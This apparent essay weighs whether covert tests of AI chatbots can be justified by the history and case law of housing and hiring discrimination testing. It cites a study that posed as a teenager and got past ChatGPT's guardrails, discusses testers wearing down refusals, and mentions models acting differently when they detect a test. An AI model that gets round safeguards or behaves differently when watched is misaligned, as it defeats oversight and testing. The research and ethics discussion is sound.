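# Covert testing of other people's AI systems: what housing and hiring discrimination tests justify

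## How paired testing works and what a covert AI test is

In covert testing, someone approaches a business as an ordinary customer, without disclosing the test, to find out how it treats people. Civil rights groups in the United States have tested landlords, estate agents and employers this way since the mid-twentieth century, and social scientists and government agencies later adopted the method. More recently, researchers, advocacy groups and journalists have begun testing chatbots in a similar way. They open an account, pose as someone else, such as a thirteen-year-old, and record the system's answers. People who think it is acceptable for an outsider to lie to someone else's AI system to learn how it behaves often point to housing tests, which US courts have accepted for decades, so it helps to know what housing testers do and what limits they observe.

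### One housing test, from advertisement to comparison

The standard design is the paired test. Two testers, alike in everything relevant except one trait such as race, approach the same provider, and a coordinator compares how the provider treated them. *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) sets out the steps of the version used in research.

The coordinator first chooses a provider. In a research study, the coordinator draws advertisements at random, usually from the rental or sales listings in the main local newspaper, and bases one test on each. Enforcement groups choose their targets because they want evidence against a particular landlord, and they can reach landlords whom a random draw would miss. *Changing Contexts and New Directions for the Use of Testing* (Freiberg and Squires, 2015) describes a landlord with hundreds of apartments in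 a mostly White part of the Bronx who never advertised and filled vacancies through the existing White tenants.

Next the coordinator matches two people. *Fair Housing Testing* (Aranda and Sewell, 2015) draws on more than 13,000 paired tests that the Urban Institute, a US research organisation, had supervised since 2011. The institute's staff matched testers on age and gender, and Aranda and Sewell recommend matching temperament too, so that an outgoing tester has an outgoing partner. The staff turned away anyone who worked in the housing industry or had close family in it. Everyone else signed a confidentiality agreement, had five or six hours of training and did a full practice test. Some recruits dropped out at that point because they found they disliked saying untrue things about themselves.

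Testers get these false details from a form. Turner, Ross and colleagues (2002) reproduced the forms from their national study for the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets*. For an apartment advertised at $851 to $875 a month, the coordinator assigned the tester a household income of $42,000 a year and a maximum rent of $900. The tester also received an occupation, an employer, a household, a reason for moving and a record of always paying rent on time. Oh and Yinger note that in HUD's national studies the minority tester always had a slightly higher income than the White partner, so income could hardly explain why an agent favoured the White tester.

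The two then contact the agent separately, close together in time but not so close as to arouse suspicion. Turner and colleagues had their testers block caller ID, ask about the advertised apartment, ask what else was available and ask to see it. Testers were not to volunteer any preference that was missing from the form. They also could not fill in a rental application or join a waiting list. If the agent offered an application, they took it with them and said they were still looking. Testers lie in conversation but stop before the paperwork because they may not legally submit false information in a rental or loan application.

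Afterwards each tester writes a report without talking to the other, and the coordinator goes through it with each of them and sets the two accounts side by side. Often only the comparison reveals anything. Freiberg and Squires describe a New York rental manager who was friendly and encouraging to Black testers while insisting that he had no apartments, and rather curt with White testers, to whom he showed apartments. A Black renter would have left that building with no reason to complain. In other New York cases agents told both testers that someone had already applied for the only apartment. When the testers came back with their supposed spouses, the White couple learned that several apartments were free and the Black couple heard that there was still nothing. (Two testers can also get different treatment by chance, which is why research studies run many pairs and analyse them statistically.)

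### Tests by letter and e-mail

A correspondence test replaces the live testers with written applications from invented people. Gaddis (2018), in *Audit Studies*, dates the first one to Britain in 1969, when Jowell and Prescott-Clarke answered 128 job advertisements with 256 applications. They matched British-born white applicants with applicants from four immigrant groups, and took care that the handwriting gave no one an advantage. In the best-known American example, from 2004, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers CVs with distinctively white or Black names, and those with white names received about 50% more callbacks.

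E-mail tests cost little and are in one respect more exact than visits. A researcher can randomly assign the name on an e-mail but not a live tester's race, so in a visit the agent may always have been reacting to some other difference between the two testers. The researcher can also send each landlord one message under a randomly chosen name, instead of a pair, and compare averages across the sample. This makes the test harder to detect. But an e-mail test covers only the first reply, so it would have missed both the friendly manager and the agent who changed his story after seeing both spouses.

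Chatbot tests derive more directly from the correspondence test than from the in-person visit. The chatbot usually receives only text, the tester can keep every word the same except the one being tested, and the invented person never has to appear in person.

### From activists' visits to national studies

Gaddis places the first in-person tests in the 1940s and 1950s, when activists and private organisations ran them with some academic help. Oh and Yinger found that a New York group, the Committee on Civil Rights in East Manhattan, tested restaurants as early as 1950 and housing in 1953 and 1954. Its testers visited 27 property firms and found discrimination against Black renters at 22 of them. Besides gathering evidence, the committee wanted to give a mixed group of volunteers first-hand experience of discrimination and a chance to work together against it.

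Civil rights groups then began using tests for enforcement. In 1960 the Congress of Racial Equality took up the case of a Black family who had heard that a Brooklyn apartment was taken. White testers from the group phoned over the following days and learned that the apartment was still available. In Chicago in 1966, campaigners working with Martin Luther King gathered enough test evidence for 74 complaints against 16 brokers. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 allowed private fair housing groups to sue, and in 1982 the Supreme Court accepted testing as an enforcement tool in *Havens Realty v. Coleman*.

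Governments were slower to run tests themselves. As late as 1978, according to Oh and Yinger, federal auditors reported that HUD officials were reluctant to use testers because some people regarded it as harassment. A few officials also doubted it was legal, although HUD's lawyers had told the auditors that it was. HUD had, however, already paid for a national research study in 1977, with 3,264 tests in 40 metropolitan areas. The 2012 study ran to 8,000 paired tests in 28 areas, according to Huffington Post's *New report demonstrates persistence of housing discrimination but understates the true extent*. In Britain, Gaddis credits tests that the researcher W. W. Daniel ran in the late 1960s with helping to extend the ban on racial discrimination to jobs and housing in 1968. Journalists have also used the method. CUNY's *Testing the Market*, a teaching case study, describes a three-year undercover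 investigation, published in 2019, in which the newspaper *Newsday* sent trained actors with identical finances to estate agents on Long Island.

Private groups still do much of the enforcement work in the United States, partly with public money that Congress has provided since a pilot programme in 1987. In July 2026 HUD tried to redirect that money away from most of these groups. In August a federal judge granted a temporary order against the plan, finding that HUD had probably acted without adequate reasons (Joun, *Memorandum of Decision*, 2026). *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling* (2026), a statement by the National Fair Housing Alliance, one of the winning parties, puts private groups' share of the country's housing discrimination complaints at three in four.

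Vecchione, Levy and Barocas (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, argue that academic audit research has drifted from its origins in social justice work. Researchers and activists often ran the early studies together, but academics later turned to correspondence studies, which need neither live testers nor community support. Cherry and Bendick (2018), in *Making It Count*, similarly argue that auditing has lost some of what made it valuable to society because researchers, especially those who rely only on documents, have pursued rigour single-mindedly. In HUD's 1989 study, for example, a Black tester got out of a car and saw the estate agent react, jump into another car and drive off. An e-mail study would have recorded at most that the agent didn't reply.

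The argument fits academic research better than testing as a whole, since fair housing groups and newspapers still send testers in person. Covert AI tests share features with both academic and advocacy testing. Advocacy groups run some of the most prominent ones and openly aim to make companies change, but they use typed personas, as academics do, and no tester loses an apartment or a job. People sympathize with housing testers partly because they stand in for people whom landlords really do turn away, so this difference matters for the analogy.

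### Four acts that people call covert AI testing

A covert test is one whose target does not know that it is being tested, or by whom. With AI systems, the term covers at least four different acts, and a person can accept one and object to another.

In the mildest form of covert test, the researcher tells no lies but does not mention that she is doing a study. For example, she might open an account in her own name, ask a chatbot how to dispute a parking fine and check the answer against the law.

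Some testers go further and invent a persona. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* describes how researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) set up a ChatGPT account for a fictional thirteen-year-old. At the time, signing up required only a birthdate that made the user at least thirteen. Common Sense Media, a US group that rates technology for families, also used teen test accounts to examine how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI handled questions about mental health. These tests have a small but awkward difference from the housing case. HUD's testers lied in conversation but stopped before the application form, whereas an AI tester may have to enter false information on the sign-up form before the conversation can begin. How much this matters is debatable, since a false birthdate on a website is much less serious than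 a false loan application.

A tester can break a company's terms of service, the contract it sets for its users, without lying. For example, a graduate student might sign up under her real name, pay for her account and have a script send the same question five hundred times, although the terms forbid automated use. She would have broken a promise without deceiving anyone. Deception often does break the terms, because many companies ban false identities, but a tester can also deceive without breaking them.

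Defeating a technical safeguard is another kind of act, in which the tester gets past a barrier the company has put up. An everyday example is a user who finds a way back in after the company has closed their account. Getting a chatbot to answer a question that its safety filter has just refused also counts. The CCDH study included some of this, since PBS reports it as evidence that a savvy teenager could get around ChatGPT's guardrails. A fairly ordinary study can therefore both use an invented child and bypass a filter, and an argument that justifies the first does not automatically justify the second. Common Sense Media, by contrast, used the products' teen protections where they existed.

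### Whom a covert AI test deceives or affects

A housing tester lies to one agent, who usually also decides whom to show the apartment to. With an AI system, these roles can be split between two companies. The deployer, which offers the service, holds the tester's account and receives the false details. The developer, which built the underlying model, may be the same company, or it may be a supplier that never deals with the tester but whose product still appears in news coverage of the test.

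Some companies also have staff who read conversations that their software has flagged, so a tester who fakes a suicidal crisis may take up the attention of someone who believes it is real. Freiberg and Squires report a milder form of this objection from housing, where critics say that repeated deceptive enquiries waste agents' time. The 2023 essay *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* points out that telling the subjects of a discrimination study about it afterwards can also distress them or expose them to legal trouble.

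A covert test can affect other users even if no one deceives them. Vecchione, Levy and Barocas note that a live tester who applies for a job may displace a real candidate. Displacement is a smaller worry with a chatbot, which can talk to many people at once, though a large automated test might slow the service down. A company frustrated by testers posing as teenagers might also make its service harder for real teenagers to use.

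The model receives the tester's false statement and acts on it. Whether this deceives anyone in a sense that should trouble the tester depends on contested questions about what such systems are. A model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. A tester can therefore have a reason to keep up the pretence towards the model even when the company knows about the test.

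People hold roughly four views on when covert tests of AI systems are legitimate. Some extend the courts' reasoning about landlords and employers to AI companies, and would let outsiders deceive a company when honest enquiry cannot expose wrongdoing. Others think that lying to a company and its staff wrongs them, however useful the findings. A third group would permit deception once a research ethics board has reviewed the plan. A fourth would let only qualified testers and public authorities run covert tests.

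Much of the disagreement is about access law and whether a tester who breaks the terms of service also breaks the law. Another question is whether covert testing is needed, since a company might give permission in advance. Housing testers enforce a statute that binds the landlord, but it is less clear what duty an AI company has that a tester could claim to enforce. A tester who pushes a chatbot hard enough may also cause the failure she reports.

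## The case for deceiving landlords and employers

People who defend testing accept that testers lie, but argue that the lie does little harm and that without it landlords and employers could break discrimination law with little risk of being caught. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, stated this view clearly in *Richardson v. Howard* (1983).

### Two sisters in Chicago Ridge

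In June 1978 Cynthia and Gale Richardson, two Black sisters from the South Side of Chicago, wanted to move out of their parents' home. They saw an advertisement for two-bedroom apartments, available immediately, at Ridge-Terrace, an 84-unit complex in Chicago Ridge, Illinois. Cynthia phoned and confirmed there were vacancies. Two days later the manager, a white woman named Lucille Chanult, told the sisters in person that she had just rented the last one. Cynthia went home and phoned again without giving her name. By Cynthia's account, Chanult said this time that at least two apartments were free.

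Cynthia took her suspicions to several agencies, and a private fair housing group assigned her a white investigator, Joan Elbert. On 22 June the two women drove to Ridge-Terrace. Cynthia waited in the car while Elbert went in, and Chanult showed Elbert one apartment and mentioned another. Half an hour later Cynthia went in and asked to see an apartment, and Chanult told her there were none. Elbert then left her phone number with a resident. When Chanult called that afternoon, Elbert asked her to hold the apartment, and the next day Elbert filled out an application and paid a deposit. She never signed a lease. Chanult held the apartment for her until 5 July, when the owner received the summons in the sisters' lawsuit.

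The owner had some answers to this. The complex advertised all year to get a discount, whether or not it had vacancies. Chanult testified that Elbert had asked her to hold the apartment on the first visit, which might explain why Chanult told Cynthia half an hour later that nothing was free. Elbert denied it. Chanult also said that someone else had already put down a deposit on the same apartment, but later contradicted herself. The case depended heavily on whom the trial judge believed, and the judge found for the owner. The judge wrote that Elbert's testimony had to be read in light of her admission that she, "a professional tester", had given the manager false information.

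The objection has some force, because Elbert had lied to Chanult and was now asking a court to take her word over Chanult's. But the appeal court ordered a new trial. It said the trial judge's treatment of Elbert was reason enough, although the judge had also applied the wrong burden of proof. Judge Cudahy, writing for the court, called it "surely regrettable" that testers must mislead landlords, but wrote that courts had long recognised this deception as "a relatively small price to pay to defeat racial discrimination".

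Cudahy's main reason was that discrimination is hard to prove without testers, which makes their evidence "frequently valuable, if not indispensable". The Richardsons' case supports him, because without Elbert their only evidence would have been an unpleasant conversation and Cynthia's account of an anonymous phone call.

Cudahy also thought that testers make good witnesses. They are more likely to be "careful and dispassionate observers" than people who believe that a landlord has just turned them away because of their race, so a court might give their evidence more weight. This seems to me the weakest part of the opinion. Testers usually know what a test is about, and HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014) quotes a warning from the social scientists Massey and Blank that a tester's own expectation of discrimination can affect the result. Cudahy himself noted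 that testers could by then sue under the Fair Housing Act, which gives them a stake in what they find. Testing groups have since dealt with some of these problems through training and separate written reports, but then those procedures make the witness reliable, rather than the mere fact of being a tester.

Cudahy's remaining reason was that tests help unbiased landlords by "quickly dispelling false claims of discrimination". The National Fair Housing Alliance, 50 of its member groups and three individual testers made the same point to the Supreme Court in their *Brief of Amici Curiae, Fair Housing Organizations and Testers* (2023), saying that tests most often find that the landlord is obeying the law. When the alliance and its members tested 117 rental firms, about a quarter treated Deaf people differently from hearing people. Between them, two of the three testers had carried out more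 than 500 tests and brought 19 lawsuits. These figures come from an interested party, but they suggest that testers are not simply collecting accusations.

The court did not discuss how the test had burdened the owner. Elbert completed an application, which HUD's research testers may not do, and kept an apartment off the market for about twelve days. A landlord has better reason to resent that than a wasted half-hour. The sisters also did not win their case on appeal. The court decided only that a judge may not discount a witness because she was a tester.

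### Why a tester who expects a lie can still sue

The precedents Cudahy relied on included the U.S. Supreme Court's *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), which concerns whether a landlord's lie harms a tester who never wanted the apartment. The harm matters because nobody can sue in a US federal court without standing, which requires an actual injury to the person who sues. *Richardson* concerns a different question, whether a court should hold the tester's own lie against her.

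Havens Realty owned two apartment complexes in Henrico County, a suburb of Richmond, Virginia. A local fair housing group, Housing Opportunities Made Equal, sent a Black tester, Sylvia Coleman, and a white tester, Kent Willis. According to their complaint, the company told Coleman that nothing was available and told Willis that there were vacancies. The trial court dismissed their claims for lack of standing.

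The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed about Coleman, based on the wording of the statute. Section 804(d) of the Fair Housing Act forbids a landlord to tell "any person", because of race, that a home is unavailable when it is available. Congress did not limit this to people who want to rent. The Court concluded that everyone has a right to truthful information about availability, and that a landlord who lies to a tester violates that right just as he would by lying to a real applicant. Coleman was therefore injured by the lie even if she expected it.

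Willis had also posed as a renter, but the company had told him the truth, so it had not violated his right to accurate information and he could not sue as a tester. He might still have had a claim as a local resident if he could show that the company's practices had deprived him of the benefits of living in an integrated area. The fair housing group could also sue if those practices had used up resources it needed for counselling. Coleman's claim as a tester still failed, because she had missed the Act's 180-day deadline.

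The difference between Coleman and Willis shows that the right to sue came from being lied to, not from testing itself. Alan Chen (2022), a law professor, points out in *Investigative Deception Across Social Contexts* that no federal statute or regulation expressly authorised testers at the time. The Court interpreted one section of one Act and did not announce a general freedom to deceive businesses in a good cause. Anyone using *Havens* to defend her covert test of a chatbot would have to find a comparable rule that gives her, or anyone, a right to a better answer than the one she received.

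A common objection is that testers bring the injury on themselves. In their brief, the fair housing groups reply with the example of a Black person who hears that a restaurant turns away non-white customers, goes there to find out and is refused a table. No court would ask whether the person had really wanted to eat there. The groups add that many testers do not expect to meet discrimination, since organisers typically don't tell them why they are testing a particular landlord. Testers who do meet it are hurt by it. In a 1992 case an appeals court upheld awards of $2,000 to each of several testers. One of them, Carla Herbig, had felt "nauseous, embarrassed, and ashamed" when she learned that the landlord had treated her differently.

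In this later version of the argument, the injury is the insult of discrimination more than the false information, partly because the Supreme Court has since ruled that a purely technical breach of a statute isn't enough for standing. The argument works well for Coleman and Herbig, who weren't pretending about their race, but less well for a correspondence test, in which the rejected applicant doesn't exist. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, note that the legal standing of organisations that test employers remains unresolved, although an employer who responds to a name because of the race it suggests has still nominally broken the law. An adult who poses as a thirteen-year-old to test a chatbot is in much the same position, because she may uncover something serious without having been insulted herself.

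### What tests found that complaints did not

Both rulings assume that much discrimination is invisible to the people it affects. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos et al., 2013), which describes HUD's 2012 study, provides strong evidence for this. The researchers ran 8,047 paired tests, 4,838 with renters and 3,209 with buyers, each matching a white tester with a Black, Hispanic or Asian one. They compared whether each tester got an appointment and how many homes the agent mentioned and showed.

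Agents rarely refused to see anyone. Nearly all the testers who met an agent heard about at least one home. But minority testers usually heard about fewer of them:

| Testers, compared with equally qualified white testers | Homes they heard about | Homes they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Black renters | 11.4% fewer | 4.2% fewer |
| Hispanic renters | 12.5% fewer | 7.5% fewer |
| Asian renters | 9.8% fewer | 6.6% fewer |
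| Black buyers | 17.0% fewer | 17.7% fewer |
| Asian buyers | 15.5% fewer | 18.8% fewer |
| Hispanic buyers | no significant difference | no significant difference |

These people probably had no way of knowing that they had reason to complain. A Black buyer who got an appointment, met a polite agent and saw four houses would not know that a white buyer with the same budget had seen five. Turner, Santos and colleagues concluded that enforcement should not depend mainly on individual complaints, and that HUD should encourage the groups it funds to test more without waiting for complaints. They also argued that landlords are more likely to obey the law when they know that testing is under way. That is plausible, but a paired test does not measure whether an agent would have behaved worse without the threat of tests.

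The study also shows that a single test can mislead. In about half of all rental visits, one tester heard about more homes than the other. Much of this was chance, so the researchers relied on a net measure, the share of tests that favoured the white tester minus the share that favoured the minority tester. For Black renters, HUD puts the net difference in who heard about more homes at 9 percentage points. The true level of discrimination is probably higher, since the testers were unusually well qualified and never applied for a home.

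Later housing tests also found unequal treatment. In an e-mail study summarised in J-PAL's *Quantifying Racial Discrimination in Major US Housing Markets*, researchers sent property managers 25,428 enquiries, three for each listing, under white, Black and Hispanic names. Managers answered 60% of enquiries under white names, 57% under Hispanic names and 54% under Black names, according to WBZ NewsRadio's *Study says landlords have bias against applicants with Black, Latino names* (2021). The researchers also checked whether the replies predicted who eventually moved in. In-person tests in Memphis found bias at nearly half of the properties, according to MLK50's *Memphis secret shoppers uncover housing discrimination in nearly half of properties tested* (2025). Twenty-one of the 28 cases involved bias against Black testers. Many of the other tests were inconclusive because managers treated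 the two testers differently for unclear reasons. An inconclusive test does not clear a landlord, so the claim that testing protects the innocent needs qualifying.

Sometimes a landlord avoids even an ordinary paired test. HUD's *Fair Housing Enforcement Organizations Use Testing To Expose Discrimination* (2014) describes a Milwaukee landlord who was never there when a Black family arrived for a viewing. A local group sent a white tester to view the apartment and had a Black tester intercept the landlord on the way out. The landlord told the Black tester that the white tester had reserved the apartment. The white tester had just turned it down, and a second white tester later confirmed that it was still available. It is hard to see how an honest enquiry could have exposed the landlord's false claim.

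Kline and colleagues used the correspondence test to find out which large employers discriminate. They sent 83,643 invented applications to about 11,000 entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. They sampled up to 125 jobs at each company, each in a different county, so that one biased manager would not determine a whole company's result. They aimed to send four pairs of applications to each job, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other. They left a day or two between pairs to avoid detection. When an employer required a personality test, they filled in answers that would pass.

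Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. An applicant could not detect a gap of that size, since three-quarters of the white applicants heard nothing either. The worst fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating, using a statistical method that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5%, so perhaps one of the 23 was innocent.

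The test wasted some of the companies' time. By my arithmetic, they tried to contact about 20,000 fictitious applicants, or an average of just under 200 per company. That is a small burden for a firm with tens of thousands of employees, but a small business might feel it more.

The researchers did not name the companies at first, but *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) graded 97 of them by name. The typical employer contacted white applicants about 9% more often than Black ones, and the worst did so about 24% more often (Michigan Public, 2024). Some companies showed no difference at all, according to WRAL TechWire's *What Researchers Discovered When They Sent 80,000 Fake Resumes to U.S. Jobs*. That finding supports Cudahy's point about clearing the innocent better than anything in his opinion does. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), a newer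 large study of this kind, examines how discrimination varies with the tasks a job involves. It used names chosen to suit people entering the labour market in 2016 and 2017, so the employer behaviour it recorded is probably much older than the paper.

Researchers can learn some things about hiring without deceiving anyone. Knowledge at Wharton's *Uncovering Hiring Bias* describes a study in which employers knew about the research from the beginning. It addressed a gap in correspondence tests, which depend on public advertisements and so miss prestigious firms that recruit on campus. But employers with the most to hide may not agree to take part in a study of hiring bias, and those that take part know they are being watched. Open research can add to covert tests, but I doubt it could have produced the list of 23 companies.

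Testers can also check for wrongs other than discrimination. HUD reports that a fair housing group in Washington State had testers pose as homeowners in trouble and phone companies that offered to rescue people from foreclosure. The testers made 47 calls, compared what they heard with the rules on fees and required disclaimers, and found 14 companies with illegal policies. These tests had no second tester, because they compared the companies' answers with a legal standard rather than with how someone else was treated. Many chatbot tests have the same design. A researcher who poses as a teenager and asks about drugs is usually comparing the answer with what a teenager ought to hear, so she needs a standard that other people accept.

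### Whose lies the law accepts

The law treats some people who practise this kind of deception much better than others. Chen compares civil rights testers with two other groups whose lies the law accepts, undercover police and union "salts" (activists who take jobs at non-union companies to organise the workers). Reporters and campaigners who do similar things risk lawsuits, and in some states prosecution.

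Chen argues that the lies are nearly identical. In every case the investigator gives a false account of who she is or whom she works for, gets into a place whose owner would have kept her out, and does so for a public purpose rather than her own benefit. Yet courts have treated the investigators differently. When an employer told the Supreme Court that a salt could not serve a company and a union at the same time, the Court unanimously disagreed and compared the salt to a detective who works undercover as a waiter. But when two television reporters took jobs at the Food Lion supermarket chain and secretly filmed staff mislabelling spoiled food, an appeals court held that they had been disloyal to their employer and had therefore trespassed. The damages for trespass were one dollar, but the jury had also awarded more than $5 million in punitive damages, later cut to $315,000, and the threat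 of such an award would worry a small newspaper. Another appeals court upheld an award of $2.4 million against anti-abortion activists who set up a fake company to film Planned Parenthood staff. Chen searched for a case in which the target of a civil rights test had even claimed trespass, and found none.

The obvious reply is that testers and police enforce the law, while journalists and activists often do not. Chen thinks that this gets things the wrong way round. Free speech law exists largely to protect public debate, and reporters and campaigners contribute to public debate more directly than a police officer does. He would therefore protect any investigator who looks into a matter of public concern, intrudes no further than the investigation requires and reports the results truthfully. Theft, sabotage and snooping into people's private lives would remain unprotected. (Chen has a side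 in this dispute, as he discloses. He has represented plaintiffs in several challenges to state laws against undercover investigations of farms.)

I find Chen convincing on the narrower point that neither the lie nor the damage to property explains why a tester is respectable and a reporter suspect. At least one court has made the same comparison, in *Desnick v. ABC*. But housing testers work under a statute that defines in advance what counts as wrong, so a landlord who obeys it has little to fear from a test. "Public concern" sets no such limit, because almost anything a large company does could qualify, and the investigator is the first to decide what does. Chen also accepts that federal law may protect the favoured practices from state bans. In 1975, for example, a federal court struck down Wisconsin's ban on housing tests.

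What an AI tester must show depends on which version of the argument one accepts. If the case for testers rests on enforcing a statute, the Center for Countering Digital Hate would have to name the one its ChatGPT study helped enforce. If Chen is right, the Center needs only an important subject, a limited intrusion and an accurate report.

### The premises to check against AI

Anyone who defends a covert AI test by citing housing tests relies on several premises. These premises mostly hold for an ordinary housing test, but any of them could fail for a particular test of an AI system.

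1. The target owes a duty to the people whom the tester imitates. A landlord may not lie about vacancies because of race. An AI tester should be able to name the law, contract or public promise that the company would be breaking.
2. The wrong is serious. Cudahy thought deception a small price for defeating racial discrimination, and he might have thought it too high a price for exposing a chatbot that gives mediocre travel advice.
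3. The people affected cannot easily discover the wrong themselves. A renter never sees how the agent treated the next caller. A teenager does see a chatbot's dangerous advice, but may not recognise it as dangerous.
4. Honest methods would miss it. A landlord who knows that a visitor is a tester can simply behave well for an hour. Whether an AI company could do the same depends on what it knows about the test and how quickly it can change its system.
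5. The deception costs the target and other people little. For a chatbot, the costs include any staff time spent on an invented emergency.
6. The tester asks only for what the business offers the public. Elbert asked to see an advertised apartment. She did not pick a lock, and her case says nothing in favour of someone who gets past a technical barrier.
7. The target would have treated a real customer the same way. This is doubtful if the tester spends two hours wearing down a chatbot's refusals and no ordinary user would.
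8. The test is accurate enough to clear the target as well as to accuse it. This should be easier with AI, since a tester can save every word and repeat the test cheaply. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), researchers ran 24,024 pairs of Black and white résumés through each of fourteen language models, about three times as many pairs per model as HUD managed in its whole 2012 study. But a tester who runs a hundred conversations and publishes only the worst three has given up this advantage.

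## The case against testers who deceive

Businesses visited by testers have argued in court that the testers get in by fraud, lose nothing, sue for money, and waste the time of honest landlords and employers. Courts have accepted parts of these arguments, and the resulting rulings limit what testers can do today.

### Consent obtained by a lie

A landlord who shows an apartment to a tester believes he is showing it to a prospective renter, and would often refuse if he knew the truth. Permission obtained by a lie usually counts for little. A man who poses as a meter reader to see the inside of a house out of curiosity is trespassing, even though the owner let him in.

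Posner (1995), in *Desnick v. American Broadcasting Companies*, took this objection seriously before rejecting it. The Desnick Eye Center had 25 offices in four Midwestern states and performed more than 10,000 cataract operations a year, mostly on elderly people covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme. In 1993 the television network ABC sent seven people with hidden cameras to pose as patients at the centre's offices in Wisconsin and Indiana. The doctors told the two who were too young for Medicare that they did not need surgery, and told four of the other five that they did. A professor of ophthalmology hired by ABC disagreed with the doctors about all four.

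The centre and two of its doctors sued for trespass, among other things. Posner, then chief judge of the Seventh Circuit, accepted that the centre would never have admitted these patients if it had known their purpose, and he refused to pretend that it had consented anyway. But the law often treats consent as valid even when a visitor obtained it by deception. Otherwise a restaurant critic who hid her identity would be a trespasser, and so would a dinner guest who only pretended to be the host's friend.

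The critic and the false meter reader both lie, but Posner distinguished them by what trespass law protects, which is the owner's control of property and private space. A restaurant owner wants diners, whatever they plan to write afterwards, but a homeowner does not want strangers in the house unless they have a job to do there. ABC's testers had entered offices that were open to anyone who wanted an eye examination, recorded only their own conversations with doctors and disrupted nothing. Posner compared them to people who pose as home buyers to gather evidence of discrimination, who he said "are not trespassers even if they are private persons". The court also rejected the claims about privacy, wiretapping and fraud. It let the centre pursue a defamation claim over the programme's suggestion that staff had rigged a machine, so testers who enter lawfully can still be sued for what they publish.

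Posner admitted that the lines he drew were "not bright". In *Judging Deception*, Levmore (2007) finds the appeal to protected interests unsatisfying and tries asking instead whether the target would have agreed to the deception in advance. Most restaurants would agree to anonymous critics, because a critic might write a rave review. This approach works less well for housing tests, because an honest landlord gets no rave review for passing and a dishonest one would never agree. If anyone's advance agreement justifies a housing test, it is the agreement of renters as a group.

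Other courts have also disagreed with Posner. In a New York case, a reporter posed as a prospective patient, much as ABC's testers had, using false identification and insurance cards. The court held that consent obtained by fraud was no defence to trespass.

*Desnick* is usually contrasted with the Fourth Circuit's decision in *Food Lion, Inc. v. Capital Cities/ABC, Inc.* (1999). Two reporters for the same ABC programme as in *Desnick* used false CVs to get supermarket jobs. In three weeks of work between them, they recorded about 45 hours of video, including in the meat-cutting room and a manager's office. Food Lion sued over the reporters' methods and did not dispute the broadcast's accuracy in the lawsuit. The jury awarded $1,400 for fraud and $1 each for disloyalty and trespass, plus punitive damages that ended up at $315,000.

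The appeal court overturned nearly all of this. Fraud requires that the victim lost something by reasonably relying on the lie. Food Lion said it had lost the cost of hiring and training two people who soon left, but under its own application form either side could end the job at any time. It had paid their wages because they did the work, and one supervisor thought that the reporter would "make a good meat wrapper". The court therefore reversed the fraud verdict and, with it, the punitive damages, which left Food Lion with two dollars.

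In the reasoning behind those two dollars, the court approved of Posner's analysis and held that the false CVs did not make the reporters trespassers. They became trespassers when they filmed for ABC's benefit in areas closed to the public while on Food Lion's payroll, because this broke the duty of loyalty that employees owe their employer. ABC's test patients owed the eye centre no such duty, and they went only where a real patient would go.

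Later cases have followed this distinction. *Undercover television reporter may be liable for trespass* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2005) describes a reporter who took a job with a Florida company that sold magazines door to door and recorded its managers' abusive treatment of sales staff. A federal judge dismissed the company's fraud and wiretapping claims but sent the trespass claim to trial because the reporter had entered places not open to the public.

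For an ordinary housing tester, then, the consent objection mostly fails, at least in courts that follow Posner. It is much stronger against someone who takes a job to get inside. Posner left open whether the result would change if the owner had put up signs forbidding testers to enter, though he thought perhaps it would not. The question matters now because many websites have the equivalent of such a sign in their terms of service.

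### A tester who never wanted the job

Testers who apply for jobs usually avoid the *Food Lion* problem by promising to turn down any offer, so they never become employees. But the employer can then argue that a tester who would have refused the job lost nothing by not getting it.

Williams (1994), in *Fair Employment Council of Greater Washington, Inc. v. BMC Marketing Corporation*, largely accepted this. In December 1990 the Council, a group that tested employers in the Washington area, sent two pairs of testers to an employment agency on successive days. The agency gave each white tester a referral to an employer but gave none to the Black testers, Ernest Tuckett and William Demps. According to their complaint, it refused even to take an application from one of them. Tuckett and Demps, both college students, sued along with the Council.

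The testers sought damages under section 1981, a law dating from 1866 that gives everyone the same right to make contracts as white citizens have. Judge Williams, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, identified two contracts that the testers might have lost, one with the agency and one with an employer. Because the testers had used fictitious credentials, the agency could have cancelled any contract with them as soon as it found out, and the court held that losing such a contract is not an injury under section 1981. The testers had also promised to refuse any job, so the agency had at most deprived them of the chance to turn down an employer's offer.

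The testers also relied on Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans employment discrimination. At the time of the tests, Title VII did not provide for damages. A court could order an employer to change its behaviour, but only at the request of someone the employer was likely to harm again. Tuckett and Demps had no evident plans to go back. Williams added that their "established record as deceivers" made it implausible that they would return as genuine applicants.

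Six years later, testers did better in Chicago. Rovner (2000), in *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services, Inc*, describes how the Legal Assistance Foundation, a public-interest law firm, tested a security company that had advertised for a receptionist. The foundation first sent the company two CVs, one from a white candidate and one from a Black candidate at least as well qualified. The company phoned the white candidate three times and did not contact the Black candidate. The foundation then sent Kyra Kyles and Lolita Pierce, two Black students with summer jobs as testers, each paired with a white tester. The company offered the job to both white testers. After the first one turned it down, Kyles phoned about her application, and the company told her that the manager had not yet decided whom to see again.

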